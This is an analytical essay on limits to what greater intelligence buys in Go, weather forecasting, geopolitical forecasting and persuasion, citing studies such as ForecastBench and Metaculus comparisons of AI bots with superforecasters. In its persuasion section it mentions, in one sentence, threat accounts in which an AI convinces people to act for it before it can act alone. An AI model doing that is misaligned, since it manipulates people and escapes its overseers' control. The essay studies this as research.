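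An amateur can beat a superhuman Go program after learning where it is weak, so a program can be better than people on average and still make mistakes that a good club player would avoid. But professionals had played and studied these programs for years without finding this weakness. The researchers found it with a second program that could practice against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Someone in a real conflict with a superhuman machine may not get to practice against it at all.

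### What carries over from games

People studied chess and Go intensively for centuries, with professional careers and large prizes at stake, and still fell well short of the best possible play. This is strong evidence against any general rule that human experts get close to perfect play, though checkers shows that they sometimes do. Marion Tinsley, the best checkers player of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten games in about forty years. In 1992 he beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws, and in 1994 they drew all six games they played before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 Chinook's creators proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, so no program could have improved much on Tinsley's results against strong opponents.

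Because of a selection effect, famous games will also have more room for improvement than a random list of tasks. People keep playing a game at the top level only if the best players can still improve, which is why adults don't hold tournaments in noughts and crosses.

Machines can reach that headroom unusually easily in board games because the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole position, and the machine can play practice games in huge numbers. By June 2024, according to VnExpress, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, at about a million a day. As Hanania pointed out, an AI couldn't rehearse a world takeover this way. Mathematical proof resembles a board game in some of these respects, since a computer can check every step. Weather forecasting resembles one only in part, because meteorologists know the physical rules well but never see the full state of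 the atmosphere.

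## Weather: a limit set by chaos

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasters build from satellite, balloon, aircraft and ground measurements. A computer model then uses the laws of physics to calculate the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches next week. The starting estimate is always slightly wrong, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, these small errors grow until the forecast shows storms in the wrong places.

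### How doubling errors limit a forecast

Suppose errors double every τ days. An initial error e₀ grows to e₀ × 2^(t/τ) after t days, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E. Solving for t gives

useful range = τ × log₂(E/e₀)

If the error doubles every 2 days (τ = 2 days) and starts at 1/32 of the tolerable level, the forecast is useful for 10 days. Each halving of the initial error adds only two days, so the forecast range grows linearly as the initial error shrinks exponentially. Adding 20 days would require measurements about a thousand times more accurate.

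This formula has diminishing returns but no ceiling, because halving the error again always extends the forecast. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that forecasts of the atmosphere do have a ceiling, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the larger features. Each halving therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than four days. In Lorenz's simple model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

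Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave rough figures for this process. Small-scale errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one meter per second in wind, and these errors then double every three days. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasting has an absolute limit of "a few weeks". *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the more specific figure of two weeks to work in the 1960s under the meteorologist Jule Charney, who extrapolated it from a five-day doubling time in an early computer model.

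### Simulating a nearly perfect forecast

Nobody can measure the atmosphere almost perfectly, but researchers can simulate forecasts that start from almost perfect measurements. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018), using the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the globe into cells about 9 km across. For each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran two sets of ten 20-day forecasts. The starting states in the first set differed by as much as the uncertainty in real estimates of the atmosphere, and those in the second set differed by a tenth as much.

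With realistic uncertainty, the forecasts for a given date differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather does after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of the uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. One 15-day forecast missed a cold spell that hit northern Europe in January 2016. After a tiny change to its starting state, the same model still missed the cold in Europe and also predicted extreme cold across most of the United States, where the weather was normal or slightly warm.

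Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of errors with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the error that keeps arriving from small features such as thunderstorms. Because of β, the error grows even if it starts at zero. Until the error nears its maximum, the effect is the same as adding a fixed amount, β/α, to both the initial and the tolerable error in the first formula. With invented numbers (a doubling time of 2 days, a tolerable error of 100 and β/α = 1), the useful range is as follows:

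| Initial error | Range without small-scale errors | Range with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 days | 6.4 days |
| 1 | 13.3 days | 11.3 days |
| 0.1 | 19.9 days | 13.0 days |
| 0 | Unlimited | 13.3 days |

The simulations matched the pattern in the last column. Halving today's initial error would extend forecasts by about two days and cutting it to a tenth would extend them by three to five, but any further reduction might add only hours or even minutes. The limits are lower for smaller features, at less than three days for those under 200 km across and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km.

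These estimates assume that the model's errors grow as real ones do. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running one pair of ten-day forecasts on an American model with 3 km cells, and the errors grew in much the same way. Finer models may show faster error growth at small scales, which would make the true limit shorter. Other meteorologists questioned the method, and other simulations have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. So two weeks is a good estimate of the limit for daily weather where most people live.

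### Where people, physics models and AI models stand

Before computers, forecasters drew weather maps by hand and judged how the systems on them would move, which gave useful forecasts for perhaps a day or two. They knew most of the physics but could not do the calculations in time. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and the result, published in 1922, was badly wrong. He estimated that it would take 64,000 people to calculate the weather as fast as it happened.

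Weather centers often score forecasts by how well the predicted departures from normal match the real ones. A perfect match scores 1, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. The first row below is only a rough equivalent.

| Forecast of large-scale weather | Useful range |
|---|---|
| Made by hand | 1–2 days |
| Best computer model, late 1980s | 7 days |
| Best computer model, 2018 | About 10 days |
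| Leading AI models, 2025 | About a third of a day more than the best physics model |
| Estimated limit | About 15 days |

The 10-day figure is for the best conditions. ECMWF says the score for its single forecast of temperature about 1.5 km up typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the score for the average of its many parallel forecasts typically reaches that level around day 10.

AI weather models learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, instead of solving the equations of physics. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that they match the accuracy of ECMWF's physics model about a third of a day further ahead, a lead similar to that model's over its counterparts at other centers. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the errors of ECMWF's own AI system,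 AIFS, are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's, and that it predicts rain equally well half a day to a day further ahead. AIFS is also better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but worse at predicting their strength.

The two measures of the AI lead are consistent. If errors double every two days, a forecast with 10% less error stays useful about 0.3 days longer (2 × log₂(1/0.9)).

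This comparison comes unusually close to measuring the return to intelligence, because AIFS and the physics model start from the same estimate of the atmosphere. Processing that estimate better extended useful forecasts of large-scale patterns by a third of a day, while halving its error would extend them by about two days. AIFS also depends on the details of the estimate. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, it had to upgrade its AI ensemble the same day, because the old version did worse with the new starting data.

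Beyond two weeks, forecasters can sometimes predict averages over a week or a season, because slowly changing parts of the climate, such as the oceans, make some outcomes more likely. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slow components. The model roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beat it on several measures in weeks 5 and 6. This is useful progress, but such forecasts still can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

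### Skill at a month, in hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and compared it with the actual weather. Software can calculate how each number in GraphCast's starting data affects the error many days later, so they used this to adjust the data and reduce the error. They repeated the process, beginning with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthening them.

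They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and it worked every time. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, so a typical error was a little over a third of its former size. They lengthened the process to 32 days for 61 cases, and those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting data were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data.

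Much of the gain from these changes evidently came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Correcting mistakes in the starting data should help any good model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same altered data to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the improvement peaked at 21% on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day.

Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this reading. They left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting data. Fitting a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. A method that flexible may be fitting the particular stretch of weather rather than correcting real errors. Vonich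 and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result means the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

AI weather models may also understate how fast errors grow. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in four recent models, errors spread to larger scales as expected, but very small errors did not grow rapidly at first. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

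Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time was skillful for 9.3 days, but small errors grew much faster in the version that moves an hour at a time, which was skillful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may come from running the network 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run backward, and it skillfully "predicted" the past for 6.5 days. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing destroy the information this would require. The missing detail makes AI models better forecasters but weak evidence about how long the real atmosphere stays predictable.

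Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that they compared their forecasts with a reconstruction of real weather, not another run of the same model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect larger scales less than Lorenz thought. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support, having found that errors already present at large scales may often limit forecasts of regional weather. If so, the limit could lie somewhat beyond two weeks.

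Even then, their method can't produce a forecast, because it needs the next two to four weeks of weather as its target. On the day a forecast is made, many slightly different starting states fit the measurements equally well but lead to different weather a month later. One of them may lead to the right weather, but nobody can tell which until the month is over. The part of the correction that is easiest to apply in advance, its average over all 732 cases, reduced errors by only 1–2%.

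### What closed the gap

If forecasts by hand were useful for two days and the limit is 15, people working unaided had about 13 days left to gain. With satellites and computers, people have gained about eight of those. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that errors in ECMWF's five-day forecasts have fallen by 40% since 1985. Over part of that period, the model's cells shrank from 40 km across to 9 km. Forecasts improved most in the Southern Hemisphere, where satellites added the most information because weather stations are sparse.

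Cleverness contributed too. One upgrade Haiden lists, which ECMWF introduced in 1997, is a better mathematical method for combining observations with the model. AI models also needed far less data than some experts had thought possible. An older estimate was that finding past weather that closely matched today's would take about 10³⁰ years of records. But most of this cleverness helped by getting more out of measurements and computers. A brilliant forecaster with only a hand-drawn map would still be much less accurate than an ordinary one with a modern forecast.

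Extending forecasts by the remaining days would be valuable. Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks in 2016 were more accurate than two-day forecasts in 1990, an improvement that may have saved billions of dollars. A much more intelligent machine might help gain the remaining days by designing better instruments and models, but somebody would still have to build and launch the instruments. If the estimated limit is right, no amount of intelligence would then produce reliable daily forecasts for next month.

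### Preparing and steering

People can often benefit from forecasts of a chaotic system without predicting it exactly. Suppose moving goods out of a warehouse costs $1,000, and a flood would destroy $20,000 worth of them. Moving the goods is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 5%. If a forecast made three weeks ahead raises that chance from 2% to 8%, the owner should move them, even though there will probably be no flood. ECMWF (2026) gives similar uses for long-range forecasts, such as preparing evacuations, reinforcing homes and stocking up on food. Building a sea wall requires even less foresight, because the wall works whenever the storm comes.

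Steering a system can also require less foresight than forecasting it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will lean a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems to a regular path. The controller measures the system again before each adjustment, so it has to predict only as far as the next one. Sensitivity to small changes, which ruins long forecasts, also lets a small push have a large effect. Nobody has steered a storm this way. Doing so would require much denser measurements and a way to push the air in the right places, and the effects on the weather more than a couple of weeks later would be unpredictable.

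## Forecasting world events: whether AI stops at the best human forecasters

Meteorologists can estimate the limit of weather forecasting by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. The limit for world events is much harder to find because nobody can rerun an election or a war. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people are already close to that limit.

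Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter so much that machines could go far beyond the best players. In many other tasks, they write, events are partly random, so much of the error is irreducible, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They put geopolitical forecasting in this group and therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

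Few people would dispute that world events are partly random. But the argument also depends on trained people being near the limit, and the essay gives little evidence for this, since its stated aim is to set out a worldview, not to defend a proposition. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives a different reason why people have usually done this work, which is that the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases to compare with a new one. These problems make forecasting hard for algorithms, but that doesn't show that people have overcome them.

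A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that we cannot judge how random the world is from our own level of understanding. Its example is predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is weak evidence about elections, because a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, while a scandal that hasn't happened yet can decide an election. But the objection is sound, as the usual way of scoring forecasts shows.

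### Splitting a forecast's error in two

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is irreducible error, which remains even if the forecaster knows the true chance exactly. Skill can reduce only the second term, (q − p)². For an event with a 90% chance, the two parts are as follows:

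| Forecast | Irreducible error | Avoidable error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Whether AI "meaningfully" outperforms people can depend on whether one looks at scores or at money. For events that have a 90% chance of happening, improving the forecast from 80% to 90% lowers the average Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09, which looks like severely diminishing returns. But in a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, a trader who knows that the chance is 90% can buy the contract for 80 cents from people who think it is 80%, and will earn 12.5% on average. If the trader bought 100 such contracts one after another, putting half of the available money into each, 90 wins and 10 losses would multiply that money about 39 times.

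The true chance p also depends on what a forecaster could know. Suppose half of 100 events will happen, and one forecaster gives each of them a 50% chance. That forecaster scores 0.25 and can't tell from the record that a better score was possible, because half the events do happen, as predicted. A second forecaster can tell that 50 of the events have a 90% chance and the other 50 have a 10% chance, and scores 0.09. Much of what looked random to the first forecaster only looked that way because of what they didn't know, so forecasters can't find the best possible score by studying their own results.

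Superforecasters are people with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters of world events. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. So regular forecasters are well short of the limit on accuracy, and the dispute is over whether the best ones are too.

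### How AI caught up

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the test includes 500 new questions about the future, so the answers cannot be in any system's training data. Software generates half of the questions from data series (for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual next month). The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

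*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. Superforecasters' error was 68% lower than the error from always saying 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The general public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd within a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap at 0.017.

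AI matched superforecasters a few months ahead of that projection, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

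"Parity" here means that there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. A test can miss a real difference if it has too little data. The Forecasting Research Institute said the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

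Earlier claims of parity were weaker because many relied on asking models about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a model that scored 0.0934 against a human crowd's 0.0952, where lower is better. The model beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities that was not applied to the crowd's, and its searches may have found articles written after the events.

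Live tournaments avoid that problem. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won on September 5, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

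Luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions, and the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which is a better test. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
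|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had clearly improved since 2025, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so either side could have been slightly ahead. The summer result, which Wilson (2026) published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is closer still and far from statistically significant. Individual professionals still had an edge in the summer. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

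Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly, because AI has matched a team of trained people without clearly passing it. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while AI developers have kept improving and resubmitting their systems. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and randomized trials have found that teams do better than individuals.

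The time gap also means that people and current AI systems have answered different questions. Bastani and colleagues adjust the scores for question difficulty, using the market's error on market questions and a statistical model on the others. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison relied on other models that had answered some questions from both sets. An error in the adjustment could easily matter when the scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

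These objections are fair, and they mean ForecastBench hasn't tested the teams Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But they don't apply to the Metaculus comparison, where ten professionals answer the same new questions as the bots each season. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to have the same fault, and would prefer an ongoing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

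Another objection is that ForecastBench's questions reward access to data more than judgment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which superforecasters noted that many questions concern weather, sports and finance. Even some market questions are of this kind, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. By contrast, someone advising a government on a possible coup may have little data.

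How much this matters depends on how much of forecasting is judgment. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen and had doubted AI forecasters a year earlier, suggests that people often rely on judgment because they have no time for analysis. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour it can do research that would take the author a week. If accuracy depends on reading that much, human limitations matter a good deal, contrary to the essay's comparison with chess. Machines would have an advantage in speed and patience even if they had none in insight.

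A superforecaster in the same survey pointed out that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Something like this happened in early 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median in March on a preliminary ranking that included only questions generated from data series. In April, after more questions had been settled, only one remained above it.

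Professional forecasters now use AI for research, so their 2026 scores partly reflect AI's abilities. People who use an AI can also copy its forecasts, so it could never beat them by much. If the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor allow human forecasters included the best AI forecasters, their prediction would be almost impossible to refute.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

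The price of a contract in a prediction market serves as a forecast, since a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Most systems on ForecastBench's main ranking receive a recent price with each market question and can score well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Measuring what a system contributes therefore requires checking whether its forecasts improve on the price.

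*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price, on an index where always saying 50% earns 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

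Two entries came close to beating the market. The superforecasters' median was better than the market price by 0.0173 Brier points, and Cassi's system was better by 0.0220. Each difference would pass an ordinary significance test if tested alone. Dominus considers that test fair for these two entries because other people had picked them out beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, although their result covers only 57 questions. It works less well for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had picked out Cassi's system for its high ranking, probably on many of the same questions.

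The test was also demanding, because Dominus compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due. That price was about ten days newer than the one in the questions and somewhat more accurate, so an entry could have improved on the information it received and still failed.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) finds that across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models did no better. In the one human round available, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecasting US interest rate decisions only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the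 low 90s percent. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's, and one decision can't show whether their certainty was justified.

The market may not be at the limit of forecasting accuracy. Matching its price is a good result, since the price combines the judgments of many people and, increasingly, their bots. But on those 57 questions the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, where lower is better. If the difference wasn't luck, at least a sixth of the market's error was avoidable.

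Betting profits also suggest that some prices are wrong. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and that the company FutureSearch earned 6% on $100,000 in about three months. If every bet were fair, the chance of multiplying money 55,000 times, as the developer did, would be at most 1 in 55,000. But among a million people betting equally boldly, up to 18 could still do it by luck. The developer's return is also one of the best in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical.

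Skill is the more likely explanation, but the kind of skill is less clear. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI can check hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to analyze each one. A superforecaster with unlimited time might have found the same mistakes. The Preseen developer didn't expect to repeat the feat, because the easy profits were gone.

### Telling a tie from a shared limit

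The present tie could mean that AI is passing the human level on its way to something much better, or that people and AI have both reached the limit of how accurately these events can be forecast. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 is an upper bound on the irreducible error in their questions. If all of that error were irreducible, the average question would be about as uncertain as an event with a 91% chance of happening. The irreducible part could also be much smaller, but we can't tell from the scores by how much.

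AI's forecasting progress has to slow at some point. At 0.016 a year, its score would fall from 0.081 to zero in about five years, and no forecaster can reach that perfect score on uncertain events. But if AI systems stop improving near 0.08, they may not have reached the limit of forecasting, because the cause could be the way developers train them. Whether the best forecasters agree with one another would be a better clue to that limit.

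If two forecasters with the same information were both as accurate as possible, they would give the same probability for every event. If their forecasts differ by d, their avoidable errors average at least d²/4. If a person forecasts 40% and a machine forecasts 60%, their avoidable errors average at least 0.01, whatever the true chance is. By the same algebra, if the average of human and AI forecasts reliably scored better than either, at least one of them, and probably both, had room to improve. Researchers could check whether averaging improves scores this way with forecasts that Metaculus already has.

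Agreement among forecasters would be weaker evidence, because it can come from shared information as well as from accuracy. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three could be near the true chance, but the two AI systems use similar language models trained on similar text, and all three forecasts may be based on the same past failures to develop a vaccine.

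The best current reason to expect AI to surpass the best human forecasters is that AI forecasters still make mistakes. Telling the Future reports that they can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability and are sometimes overconfident. Unless these faults are too rare to affect its score, a system that has them is below the limit of forecasting accuracy. If the best people only tie with such a system, they are probably below the limit too. This evidence comes from someone who works with an AI forecasting company.

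Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses the opposing case, which Daniel Reeves bases on a study he coauthored in 2010. That study found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenues. Traders with money at stake hardly improved on the models, so perhaps there was little left to predict.

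Sports are a poor guide to the rest of the world, however, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. The best sports forecasts in the study scored about 0.04 better than always saying 50%. Metaculus professionals beat that baseline by about 0.13 on questions that are mostly geopolitical. This suggests that politics is more predictable than sports, but it doesn't show how much forecasts could still improve, because some of the larger gain comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

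Astral Codex Ten gives 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. On a scale where the average person scores 0, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, it estimates that AI might reach 56 if its advantage over people were as large as the markets' advantage over the formulas in Reeves's study. It gets 65 from a similar comparison with Samotsvety, a team that has outperformed ordinary superforecasters. Both estimates assume that the next improvement will be as large as an earlier one, which Reeves doubts.

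### Conditional and long-range questions

Most of these contests ask whether something will happen within a few months. Governments and companies more often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at these questions. So AI has room to improve at least to the human level, although nobody knows how far the best people are from the limit.

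Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. A stock market crash may be more likely if the Democrats win the next election, but only because a bad economy would cause both. To measure the effect of the election itself, one would have to see what happened under each result, starting from the same conditions.

Researchers at the institute are trying this in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as often as they like. The same method could measure the limit on forecasting directly. If a city falls in 70 of 100 replays from the same position, its true chance of falling is about 70%, and the formula above gives any forecaster's avoidable error. Freeciv is much simpler than world politics, but these replays would show whether people and AI tend to stop improving at the limit or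 well before it.

Long-range forecasts are difficult to test because the answers take years to arrive. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long. Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, who thinks people still have an edge over periods of years. For many events, the irreducible error also grows with the time horizon. Polls help predict an election next month, but not one in 2040, whose candidates nobody knows. Slow trends such as population aging are an exception, since most people who will be old in 2040 are already adults.

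Forecasters have done poorly at predicting the progress of AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. A single miss like this could be chance, but according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some AI specialists did better with much the same public information. If they weren't just lucky, the top human and AI forecasters could have avoided part of their error, so the best humans and the best AIs can perform equally well while both are still well short of the limit of forecasting accuracy.

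### The Fragile Families study

An older experiment supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more directly. In 2020 Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published the results of a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organizers gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, up to the time the child was nine. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

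The best predictions of grades and material hardship had only about 20% less squared error than guessing the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was about 5%. A simple formula with four pieces of information did almost as well as the best of the 160 teams. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were mostly wrong for the same families.

When so many methods fail on the same cases, the most likely cause is that the data don't contain the answer, although about 2,000 families may also have been too few to reveal subtle patterns. A parent might fall ill when the child is twelve, three years after the data ended, so nobody could have found the illness in the data. The survey might also never have asked about an uncle who helps with homework, but an interviewer could have learned about him. An AI system that interviewed every family each month, with their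 consent, might predict much better than the 160 teams did. Most of that improvement would come from the interviews, and a careful human analyst with the same transcripts might achieve much of it too.

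## Persuasion: whether abler models change more minds

Many accounts of dangerous AI depend on persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. But better thinking may help less in persuasion than in chess, because the limit may lie in the audience. Even a perfect argument achieves nothing if people have already made up their minds or stop reading.

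Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay covered both forecasting and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A reader who quotes the prediction on AI Snake Oil, the pair's own site, suggests it may hold because people who notice someone working against their goals start to analyze the attempt and respond differently, so the persuader has to keep adapting. The prediction is about acts that harm the person persuaded, whereas most experiments have measured opinions.

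### A plateau in single messages

The first large experiment on model size found something like a ceiling, with the leading models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on 10 American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models seemed to do better only because they stayed coherent and on topic, which many smaller models could also do.

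That plateau applied only to single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% further.

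The 2025 study also measured what makes a model more persuasive in conversation:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
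| Choosing the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
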